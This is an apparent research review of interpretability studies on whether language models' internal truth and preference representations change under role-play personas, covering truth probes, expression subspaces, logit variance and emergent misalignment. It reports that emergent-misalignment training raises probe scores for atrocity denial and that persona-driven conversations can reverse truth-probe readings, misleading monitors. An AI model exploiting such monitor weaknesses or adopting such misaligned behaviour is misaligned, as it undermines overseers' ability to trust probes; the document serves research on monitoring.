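*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests historical personas whose beliefs differ from modern ones. Ten are historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five are general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, a language model wrote two sets of 120 statements that are false by today's knowledge. The persona would have accepted the "era-believed" statements, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected the "era-false" ones. Because both sets are false, if a persona raises the scores of one set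 more than the other, the difference can't be due to the truth of the statements.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways. They described the character in the prompt, gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the person, fine-tuned it on 300 answers in character, or used a longer procedure called character training. In character training, the model learns from a written account of the character's outlook and from self-descriptions it writes in character.

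They compared these methods with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They fitted the truth probe on 1,600 labelled statements and refitted it for each fine-tuned model. They rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The "lift" is how far training moved a set of false statements up this scale.

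| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift toward "true" | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Later answers consistent with the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning made the model speak as the character in 98.4% of tests but hardly changed the probe's reading. When challenged, the model often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play changes little of what a model represents as true, and that emergent misalignment changes more.

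The three lifts are not strictly comparable, because those for persona fine-tuning and character training were measured on era-believed statements, and the one for emergent misalignment on statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible. Elsewhere, the paper describes +0.124 as the difference between the changes in era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30, and gives +0.201 for layer 56. Layer 56 is probably the safer choice, because at layers 24 to 30 the original truth probe ranked statements in a chat format no better than chance.

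A better comparison used 7,049 examples for each kind of training. Fine-tuning Llama to be Ada Lovelace gave a lift of 0.17, and emergent-misalignment training gave a lift of 0.44.

In the behavioural tests, the misaligned models defended false statements at high rates on every subject, including harmless facts. This suggests that the training made them less likely to back down in general, which would raise the defence rate without changing what they represent as true.

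### Why a large protection gap can go with a small lift

The paper also reports a "protection gap" of +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, which seems to contradict a lift of only +0.05. The gap is the difference between two changes:

gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score).

It can be large even when the era-believed score doesn't rise at all. The paper gives a breakdown at layer 30:

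| Statements | Change in raw probe score after persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.07 |
| Era-false | −1.67 |
| True now and accepted in the persona's era | −1.00 |
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.55 |

The gap here is −0.07 − (−1.67) = +1.60, even though all the scores fell, including those of true statements. The scores of era-believed statements fell least. The gap of +0.93 comes from layer 56 but has the same explanation. The gap and the lift also have different units, since the gap uses raw probe scores and the lift uses a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

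On that second scale, the era-believed statements scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, while true statements from the same era scored 0.86. Fine-tuning raised the era-believed statements by only 0.05, so they must have started near 0.38. The probe therefore scored outdated theories well above ordinary falsehoods even before fine-tuning, perhaps because they sound plausible or appear often in old texts. This fits the researchers' warning that truth probes may measure coherence or likelihood.

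The gap also doesn't depend entirely on the particular persona. At layer 30, it was +0.88 with 32 biographical facts about the right person, +0.67 with facts about the other personas, and +0.33 with neutral encyclopaedia facts. Much of the effect in this test may come from a context that suggests the past, or from a longer prompt.

The researchers also looked for a direction that represents what a persona would endorse. A labelled probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model may therefore encode historical opinion separately from truth. But a language model wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, so the probe could also have learned to recognise the style of old scientific theories.

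### When a conversation reverses the reading

Role-play can have a much larger effect than these lifts suggest. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and fitted a labelled probe to tell the factual answers from the others. They then measured

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

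where φ is the probe's raw score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other answer. A positive margin means that the probe favours the facts overall, and a negative one means that it favours the errors.

The researchers first fitted the probe only on questions with no earlier conversation. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate, which is the factual answer unless an instruction changes it. The researchers fitted a new probe that included opposite-day examples labelled with the factual answers, so that the instruction alone could no longer reverse the margin.

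The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe remained roughly right about basic science but reversed on questions related to the conversation. This happened even when another model had written the conversation and Gemma only read it. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

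Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents facts according to the role the conversation gives it. For some of their questions, this might not be an error. In "Do you experience qualia?", "you" refers to the speaker, so if the speaker is a conscious machine in a story, the right answer is "yes". When the researchers had two characters argue about whether they were conscious, the factuality reading swung back and forth, as one would expect if the probe followed the current speaker. Asking about language models in the third person would help to show whether the model's representation of the world had changed or only its representation of the speaker.

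Either way, the result shows that anyone using a truth probe to monitor a conversation could be misled. The probe would have appeared to work when checked on general knowledge, even in the same conversation, while it gave reversed readings on the topic under discussion.

### Removing the instruction from the readout

An instruction can also change the word that expresses a judgement. A model that judges an answer to be correct should output "Yes" when asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "No" when asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judgement from the word.

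They began with an ordinary labelled probe, which they call a readout. It reads the hidden state at the final layer just before the model answers, and its direction w is the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Give the model the same input under two instructions, a and b, and subtract one hidden state from the other to get h⁽ᵃ⁾ − h⁽ᵇ⁾. The input stays the same, so the difference reflects the instruction.
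2. Centre these differences across many inputs and find the directions along which they vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix E and span the "expression subspace".
3. Remove the part of the readout that lies in this subspace:

w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The judgement entry is +1 if the model judges the answer right and −1 if it judges it wrong. The word entry is +1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if it is about to output "No". When the question is "correct?", the two entries always match, so the readout gives them equal weight, w = (1, 1).

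| Model's judgement | Question | Hidden state | Original readout | Isolated readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "correct?" | (+1, +1) | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong | "correct?" | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Right | "incorrect?" | (+1, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong | "incorrect?" | (−1, +1) | 0 | −1 |

Under the negated question, the original readout gives 0 for every answer. The differences between the two questions are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the expression subspace consists of the word entry alone. Removing it leaves w = (1, 0), which works for both questions. The method needs a mixture of judgements, because if the model had judged every answer right, every difference would have been (0, 2) and centring would have erased them all.

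Jang and colleagues used five response formats, such as "Yes/No" and "A/B", and typically removed eight directions. To build the subspace for correctness, they also used pairs of ordinary and negated questions from two other tasks, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and safety (whether a response is safe). They kept the negated correctness question for testing. For entailment and safety, they took the negation pairs from the correctness task instead.

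| Test condition | Model's logit margin | Original readout | Isolated readout | Readout fitted on this condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over models. In each row, the isolated readout scored close to a readout fitted with labels for that condition, and in the safety test it scored slightly higher.

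The readout and the model's answers tended to fail in different cases. On the trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well, and its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.853. But the original readout scored 0.174, so it ranked most answers backwards. It relied heavily on the word the model was about to produce, and the better a model follows the negated instruction, the worse such a readout performs. Removing the expression subspace raised the readout's score to 0.829.

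Most of the improvement depended on including examples of negation from another task. The AUROC for the negated correctness question rose only to 0.733 with the five response formats alone, compared with 0.801 with the negation pairs alone. A researcher therefore has to anticipate the kind of instruction that will cause problems, but not the task it will appear in.

Reading an earlier layer would also have avoided much of the problem. Halfway through the models, the original readout had an AUROC of 0.786 for the ordinary question and 0.783 for the negated one. Nine-tenths of the way through, the AUROC for the negated question had fallen to 0.632.

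In another test, Jang and colleagues fitted the readout to the model's own Yes/No answers instead of the correct ones, then examined inputs where the model's answers to the ordinary and negated questions contradicted each other. The isolated readout predicted the model's answer to the ordinary question with an AUROC of 0.953, even while the model was processing the negated one. But the researchers had fitted the readout to answers to the ordinary question, so the test doesn't show that those answers were more sincere than the answers to the negated question.

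This method would be harder to apply to personas. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" shouldn't change a model's judgement, so researchers can reasonably treat the difference between the hidden states as a difference in expression. Changing the persona from the Assistant to Darwin may change tone, vocabulary and what the model represents as true, all at once. Removing every direction that differs between personas would produce a stable readout, but it could do so by deleting the changes in belief that the researcher wanted to detect.

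### A preference vector shared across personas

Preferences, like beliefs, might belong to a persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that task over others. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the utilities from hidden states. The probe's direction is the "preference vector". For new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities.

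The researchers fitted this probe on the default Assistant and applied it to six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences should have had a similar correlation with the sadist's utilities. This probe's predictions instead had a weak positive correlation with them (+0.243). For every combination of training and test persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

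The vector also affected which of two tasks the model chose. The researchers added it to the hidden states for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they went from subtracting it for a task to adding it, the chance that the model chose that task rose from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six personas. The personas thus seem to share part of a mechanism for valuing tasks, even when they value different tasks.

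The preference vector can look like a truth probe. Under the Assistant persona, it separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations. When the prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar, the separation reversed to −1.84. A researcher who tested only the Assistant might have concluded that the vector represented truth, when it may represent whatever the current persona favours. However, a comparison probe fitted to the output of a separate text-encoding model also reversed under some instructions to lie, so the words of the prompt may explain part of the change.

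Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single character underneath the personas. If the Assistant were always present behind the others, a probe's prediction errors should lean towards the Assistant's preferences. They leaned mainly towards those of the persona used to train the probe. After the researchers accounted for that persona and the one being tested, the errors leaned no more towards the Assistant than towards several other personas, and they leaned slightly more towards the mathematician.

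The sharing may not extend to personas created by fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the predictions of a probe fitted on the original Assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. A probe fitted on the sadist and tested on the Assistant had a correlation of +0.05. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes did transfer to fine-tuned characters. The two experiments used different models, personas and training, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

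### Where these tests use labels

Most of these tests depend on correct labels at some point, including the one with "label-free" in its title.

| Test | Steps that use correct labels | Steps that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Fine-tuning the models, fitting the supervised probes, choosing signs and layers, scoring | Fitting CCS and PCA, apart from their signs |
| Historical personas | Fitting and refitting the truth probe, setting 0 and 1 on the scale, choosing layers, sorting statements by truth | Inducing the personas, testing whether the model defends a claim |
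| Changing conversations | Balancing the questions, fitting the probe, choosing the layer, computing the margin | Running or replaying the conversations |
| Expression subspace | Fitting the main readout, balancing the entailment and safety data, scoring | Finding the subspace, fitting a readout to the model's own answers |
| Preference vector | Checking how the vector treats true and false statements | Fitting the vector, which uses the model's choices |

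The historical personas also need labels for what Darwin or Thucydides would have believed. A language model produced these labels, and a newer version of it checked them.

Fine-tuning can also require refitting the probe with new or reused labels. On Llama 3.3 70B, the truth directions before and after persona fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so they were nearly the same. After emergent misalignment the similarity was 0.58, and after character training it averaged 0.40. Anyone comparing such models has to choose between the old probe and a new one, and the choice can change the result. For the denial of historical atrocities, emergent misalignment gave a lift of +0.29 with a new probe and +0.48 with the old one.

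### Whether there is a single believer

Looking for "the model's own judgement" assumes that the model has one, and it may not. If a model simulates many characters and the Assistant is only its default, perhaps every belief we find belongs to one of those characters.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which entity would hold a model's beliefs if it had any. One candidate is the model itself, but its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs predicts it well. Another is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Two more candidates involve personas, one tied to a particular conversation and one to the model as a whole.

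The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that only the transcript and the model's fixed weights persist through a conversation, so the character we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries forward information the model has already computed about earlier words. By their count, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions) when it predicts the token after the 101st. They think this is a good reason to treat the virtual instance as something that might have beliefs.

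How we should interpret a probe depends on whose beliefs it measures. If beliefs belong to the model as a whole, a truth reading that reverses during a conversation is an error or an inconsistency. If they belong to the virtual instance, the reversal may correctly reflect a change of mind. Two conversations could then give opposite readings that are both correct, because each reading is about a different instance.

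The experiments don't support the view that a model has one fixed set of beliefs, or the view that each persona has an entirely separate set. Probes could still read the correct answers from the model's activations on Bob's prompts, and persona fine-tuning barely changed the truth probe, so a new persona doesn't necessarily replace what the model represents as true. But conversations could reverse a probe's reading of whether a statement was factual, emergent misalignment raised the scores of some false statements, and the preference experiments found no common character behind the personas.

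One possible explanation for these results is that a model first works out the facts and then adapts them to the persona or instruction. The quirky models and the negated questions fit this account, because in both cases the correct judgement was readable in the middle layers and the disruption came later. The changing conversations fit it less well, because the reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model.

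Eliciting latent knowledge may not require attributing a belief to the model or a persona. In the vault example, we want to know whether the diamond is still there, and any reliable record of that in the hidden states would do. But a record that stays the same across personas isn't necessarily reliable. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and then applied them to Alice's. These probes, too, failed to switch to the model's new output. Bob's mistakes seem to have remained readable while the model answered correctly as Alice, so we could not have used stability alone to determine which of the two was right.

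## Whether logit variance and other output measures reveal hidden separation

Most of the measurements in the last two sections need access to a model's hidden states, but people who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually see only its outputs. Logit variance, which here measures how much the margin between "Yes" and "No" varies across personas, is an imperfect indicator of how strongly the hidden states separate by persona. If the margin changes a lot from one persona to the next, the hidden states must be changing too. But hidden states can also change without moving the margin, and the margin can vary for reasons unrelated to personas.

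### The logit margin reads a single direction

Since each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state and one row of the model's output matrix, the logit margin is

m = u·h,

where u is the row for "Yes" minus the row for "No", and h is the final hidden state after the model's last rescaling. This has the same form as a linear probe, except that nobody fitted u to detect personas.

Suppose that a model plays two personas equally often. Let D be the difference between their average hidden states and S the covariance within each persona, which we take to be the same for both. The two average margins differ by u·D, so each lies half that distance from the overall average, which contributes (u·D)²/4 to the variance. Variation within each persona contributes uᵀSu. The total is

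Var(m) = uᵀSu + (u·D)²/4.

By contrast, the separation index from the section on personas, d′ = √(DᵀS⁻¹D), doesn't involve u. More spread within a persona raises the variance of the margin but lowers d′.

Three invented cases show how much the measures can differ. In each case, every hidden state has two entries and u = (1, 0), so the margin is the first entry.

| Case | Difference between personas, D | Variance of each entry within a persona | Variance of the margin | d′ |
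|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 6) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | (0, 0) | 9 and 1 | 9 | 0 |
| C | (2, 0) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

In case A the personas hardly overlap, but they differ only in the second entry, which doesn't affect the margin. In case B the personas are identical, and the margin varies for other reasons. From highest to lowest, the cases rank B, C, A by variance and A, C, B by separation.

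Both extremes are plausible. A pirate persona and a librarian persona might both answer "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" with equal confidence and then continue in completely different voices, as in case A. A single persona might answer a mix of easy and hard questions with very different margins, which would look like case B.

Margin variance is also unreliable for comparing models because it depends on the length of u. If one model's u is twice as long as another's, its margin has four times the variance even when the hidden states are the same, but d′ is unchanged.

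### Splitting the variance by persona

Someone who has condition tags can calculate the two parts of the variance separately. Dividing the gap between the average margins by the standard deviation within a persona gives a separation index for the margin alone:

d′_margin = |u·D| / √(uᵀSu).

This is 0 for cases A and B and 2 for case C. It ranks C above B, unlike the total variance, but it still doesn't distinguish A from B.

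The margin's index can never exceed the full d′ of the final hidden states. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(u·D)² ≤ (uᵀSu)(DᵀS⁻¹D),

and dividing both sides by uᵀSu gives d′_margin² ≤ d′². A clear gap between two personas' margins therefore proves that the final hidden states separate at least that well. The absence of a gap proves nothing. The two indices are equal only when u happens to be parallel to S⁻¹D, the direction that linear discriminant analysis would choose.

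Averaging over questions can also hide a persona's effect on the margin itself. Suppose a sailor's margin is +2 on questions about the sea and −2 on questions about farming, and a farmer's is the reverse. Both average 0, although the persona changes every answer. To detect this, researchers need to measure how the persona's effect varies between questions. They also need several wordings of each prompt, because with only one they can't tell the effect of the persona from the effect of the wording.

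*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows how much the wording can matter. It tested Jev, a decision system, on complaints that two language models had rewritten in 36 guises. The persona here is the supposed writer of the complaint, so it is a source and not a character that the system plays. The researchers split the variation in the probability of a monetary remedy for the same complaint as follows:

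| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Persona, with the same effect on every complaint | 0.04% |
| Persona, with an effect that depends on the complaint | 1.5% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| The particular combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the options and random noise | 12% |

The total mostly measures paraphrasing rather than persona separation. The researchers also measured how far apart two sets of output probabilities were, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The average distance was 0.091 between two paraphrases written for the same persona and 0.092 between two written for different personas. The 39% could still include persona effects that appear with only one of the rewriting models, because this design can't separate those effects from paraphrasing.

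### What studies of output variance have measured

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed the variance of logits directly, though across prompt templates, not personas. They combined 500 examples from each of several datasets with 12 templates that meant the same thing, and ran 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on the resulting prompts. They then used analysis of variance to split the variation in the next token's logit between the template and the question. The template accounted for more of the variation than the question in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

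The result supports the warning about wording, but it concerns the variance of single logits. Adding 5 to every token's logit under one template would change that variance without changing any probability, so part of the variance attributed to the template could come from shifts that don't affect the answer. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits would remove such shifts.

Liu and Chu also relate outputs to distances between hidden states. If two prompts produce states that differ by Δh, the change in the log probability of an answer satisfies approximately

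|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where g is the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability changes as the state moves. They use this as an upper limit on how much the output can change, but we can also read it in the other direction. If ‖g‖ is 0.1 and the log probability changes by 2, the states must be at least about 20 apart. A change in the output thus sets a minimum distance between the states, but never a maximum. Nor is raw distance the same as separation, since it tends to grow with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers for prompts with the same meaning.

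Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, come closer to the question, because they measured how much answers vary across personas and also examined hidden states. They asked models to answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per item, with ratings from 0 to 5. They calculated two quantities:

- The spread between personas, S_out, is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on an item, averaged over items.
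- The spread between repeats, σ̄, is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one persona gives to one item, averaged over all personas and items.

The researchers then fine-tuned four model families on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment. The spread between personas rose by 37% to 112%, but the spread between repeats rose more. Repeatability, which the researchers define as 1/σ̄, fell by 66% to 88%, so the spread between repeats grew to between about three and eight times its original size. Relative to that noise, the personas became less distinct in every family, although the spread between personas alone suggests that they became more distinct.

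Even this ratio isn't a version of d′, because the spread between repeats doesn't measure how much the hidden states vary within a persona. An identical prompt produces the same hidden state each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, and the rating is the first token of the answer, so the spread comes from randomly sampling that token.

For the hidden states, Costa and Vicente gave three versions of Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona descriptions without any questions. They then estimated how many directions the resulting states varied along, using the participation ratio

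PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. At the final layer, training on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. The average difference over all 94 layers was only about half a point.

So the spread of the outputs rose while the hidden states varied along fewer directions, at least near the end of the model. The personas did not necessarily move closer together, because the participation ratio can fall while total variance rises. For example, variances of 4, 4 and 4 give a ratio of 3, while variances of 16, 1 and 1 give about 1.3 despite their larger total. Measuring d′ on the same states would have shown more directly how separated the personas were.

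### Using the whole vocabulary

The margin covers one direction, so an obvious improvement is to use the logits of every token. The simplest way is to add up their variances. Whether this helps depends on how strongly each direction of the hidden state affects the logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes this with a singular value decomposition. The output matrix has a set of perpendicular directions vᵢ, each with a strength σᵢ, and moving the state one unit along vᵢ moves the logits by a total distance of σᵢ. The summed variance is therefore

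Σᵢ σᵢ² Var(vᵢ·h).

Suppose the first entry has a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.1 in all three cases. The summed variances are then 1.10 for case A, 9.01 for case B and 2.01 for case C. The ranking is as wrong as before, because the direction that separates the personas in case A hardly changes the logits.

Real models have many weak directions. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark space", and the logit lens effectively overlooks them. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), weak directions like these account for a substantial part of a hidden state's length but have little direct effect on the next token. Something like case A is therefore possible, though this doesn't show that the weak directions contain persona information.

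Weak directions can also affect the outputs indirectly, through the rescaling before the output matrix. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and the second entry has no direct effect on any logit. Dividing the state by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the second entry, the state would be (3, 0) and would rescale to (1, 0), which gives a larger margin. An entry with no direct effect on the logits can therefore make the model less confident. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the combined activity of two sparse autoencoder features in the weak directions correlated strongly with the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

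Adding up variances wastes most of what the vocabulary contains. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that a full set of output probabilities is enough to reconstruct the final hidden state up to a linear map. The argument is short. The log probability of token i is

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h),

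where wᵢ is the token's row in the output matrix. The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting the log probability of a reference token removes it:

log pᵢ − log p_ref = (wᵢ − w_ref)·h.

Each such difference is a known number that depends linearly on h. If the hidden state has n entries, n differences form a vector y = Ah, where A is an n-by-n matrix. If no row of A is a linear combination of the others, A has an inverse, so y contains all the information in h.

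A user who can't see the output matrix doesn't know A, but this doesn't matter for measuring separation, because d′ stays the same under any invertible linear map:

(AD)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(AD) = DᵀS⁻¹D.

With enough log probabilities and condition tags, a user could calculate the same d′ as someone with access to the final hidden states.

In Case A, for example, suppose that two tokens have log probabilities, relative to a reference token, of h₁ and h₁ + 0.1h₂. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.1h₂. The two personas differ by 0.6 on this quantity, and its standard deviation within a persona is 0.1, so d′ is again 6. The outputs therefore contain the information, although the variance of the margin discards it. Recovering it requires precise log probabilities, because rounding them to whole numbers would hide most of a difference of 0.6.

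The method needs only n + 1 log probabilities at each step. Nazir and colleagues estimate that this is around 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. They used 100 extra tokens chosen at random because some tokens have nearly dependent rows. Many services show log probabilities only for the most likely tokens, which would usually be far too few.

### Why the final state isn't enough

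The theorem covers the final layer at the position just before the next token. It doesn't guarantee that a separation at an earlier layer will still be present there.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different states at the last token, even after training. In principle, the final state therefore determines the prompt, and so every earlier state. But states can differ without being well separated. Suppose that two personas lie at +5 and −5 along some direction in a middle layer, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, and that later layers cancel 99% of the gap without reducing the other variation. The personas are then at +0.05 and −0.05, and d′ along that direction falls from 10 to 0.1. A sufficiently complex calculation might still recover the persona, but a linear probe along that direction could not do so reliably.

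The prompt-recovery experiments of Nazir and colleagues suggest that this is a practical limitation too. They trained a separate model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the log probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. It reconstructed 24.3% of prompts exactly from the log probabilities for one generated token, and 40.5% from those for 16 tokens. The researchers suggest this is because a model may not reveal some parts of the prompt until later in its answer.

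How much information the final layer loses probably depends on the property being measured. Cintas and colleagues found that statements for and against a persona were easiest to separate in the last layers, which is encouraging for output measures. But the correct answers in the quirky models and the negated questions were easier to read in the middle layers.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities with its hidden states for another property, whether a sentence is grammatical. The probability that a model gave to a sentence correlated only moderately with the score of a probe on the model's hidden states. Adding that probability to the probe's input didn't consistently improve the probe, perhaps because the hidden states already contained much of the information. The researchers could predict the probability from the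 hidden states fairly well, but the probability was a weaker guide to the probe's score.

### Swapping the output matrix

A weak output signal can mean that the hidden state lacks the information or that u points the wrong way. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a way to tell these apart during training. They call the output matrix the "readout" and keep the hidden state fixed while replacing the readout with one from another stage of training. For a hidden state from stage t and a readout from stage s, the margin is

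m⁽ᵗ,ˢ⁾ = h⁽ᵗ⁾ · (w⁽ˢ⁾_correct − w⁽ˢ⁾_incorrect).

In one example, the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the possible next words are "is" and "are". An early version of Pythia-1B scored "is" higher, but when the researchers applied the fully trained model's readout to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher.

This swap raised accuracy across a set of such prompts from 80.0% to 92.5%. However, the improvement depended on how the coordinates of the later readout lined up with the early hidden states. Rotating the later readout to match the early one as closely as possible reduced accuracy to 56.6%. The unrotated swap therefore shows that some direction in the early states gives better answers, but not that the later readout is better in every respect.

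Probes gave clearer evidence. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, about 0.4% of the way through, a probe trained with labels could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, as was the best choice from any of the readouts at intermediate stages. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, also stayed near chance, so the first probe was detecting something the model had computed.

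At that stage, the hidden states separated singular from plural subjects, but the margin between the relevant verbs did not. This is case A in a real model, although the property is grammatical number and the model had barely begun training.

He and colleagues also trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the outputs caught up with what a probe could read, though the final losses were nearly the same. The larger models' outputs also caught up on several tasks later in training, so the experiment doesn't show that finished models have similarly large gaps between their outputs and what a probe can read.

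The readout can also cause variation in the outputs of finished models. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) examined why a model's accuracy depends so much on which worked examples appear in the prompt. The geometry of the hidden states differed little between good and bad sets of examples. The main difference was how well the states lined up with the readout. In such a case, outputs can vary widely with almost no change in the separation between categories.

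These results matter for any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change both the hidden states and the readout. When one model switches between personas, the readout stays fixed, so every difference in the logits comes from the hidden states. Swapping the readouts of the original and fine-tuned models would show whether an increase in the spread of outputs, like the one Costa and Vicente found, comes from the hidden states.

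### Persona distance and the model's outputs

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), which studies whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct recognises its own writing, is the closest test of the link for personas. It compared distances between hidden states with several output measures, but not with logit variance.

G. used 22 personas, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate and a dragon. Each persona wrote one-sentence summaries of the same 30 news articles. The distance between a persona and the default Assistant was the distance between their average hidden states under the instruction "You are" followed by the persona. There were three output measures:

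- The log-likelihood ratio is log q_p(x) − log q_A(x), where x is a text that persona p wrote, and q_p and q_A are the probabilities that the model gives it as that persona and as the Assistant. It is large when the persona predicts its own text much better than the Assistant does.
- The entropy gap is the average entropy of the model's predictions when it reads the persona's text as the Assistant, minus the average when it reads the text as the persona.
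- The authorship claim rate is the probability that the model, as the Assistant, answers "Me" when asked who wrote the text.

At layer 5 of 80, the distance from the Assistant had these correlations across the 22 personas:

| Output measure | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | +0.73 |
| Entropy gap | +0.66 |
| Authorship claim rate | −0.88 |

When a persona's hidden states were further from the Assistant's, the Assistant predicted the persona's text less well and claimed less often to have written it. The claim rate was 0.89 for the librarian persona and 0.05 for the pirate.

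The log-likelihood ratio is related to logit variance, which makes this result more relevant than it first appears. Let δ be the amount by which a token's logit changes when the model switches from the persona to the Assistant. If the changes are small, the expected log-likelihood ratio for one token is approximately

½ Var(δ),

where the variance runs over the vocabulary and gives each token a weight equal to its probability. For two equally likely tokens with changes of +0.2 and −0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the expected ratio about 0.02. Here the variance concerns differences between two personas, so it leaves out variation that both share, such as how confident the model is about the article's subject. G. also added up the ratio over whole texts, so it draws on many predictions and not just one pair of tokens.

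The correlations have several limitations. Distance accounts for only about 53% of the variation in the log-likelihood ratio (a correlation of 0.73), and 22 personas is a small sample. The distance isn't adjusted for the spread within each persona. Layer 5 also gave the strongest correlations, although the absolute values at other layers ranged from 0.58 to 0.73 for the log-likelihood ratio and from 0.74 to 0.88 for authorship claims. The correlations were already fairly strong at layer 0, so part of the distance may come from the words in the instruction.

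The main reason for caution is that the pattern fails when the model judges authorship as another persona. Across the 22 other judges, the correlation between distance and claim rate averaged only −0.26, ranging from −0.74 for Shakespeare to +0.29 for a conspiracy theorist. The entropy gap, redefined to compare the judge with the writer, still worked for judges close to the Assistant, such as the professor (−0.81) and the librarian (−0.76), but not for the most distinctive ones.

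No ordinary distance could have predicted how often each persona claimed the other's texts for all pairs, because a distance is the same in both directions. The pirate claimed the dragon's texts 97% of the time, but the dragon claimed the pirate's only 30% of the time.

G. found that the best predictor of whether a distinctive judge claims a text was the Assistant's entropy on the text minus the judge's. For example, a pirate tends to claim a text if the model predicts it with more certainty as a pirate than as the Assistant, whoever wrote it. G. also tried each of the other personas in place of the Assistant, and the Assistant was among the three best choices for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. G. speculates that the model compares the current persona with the Assistant because it has no easy access to any third persona.

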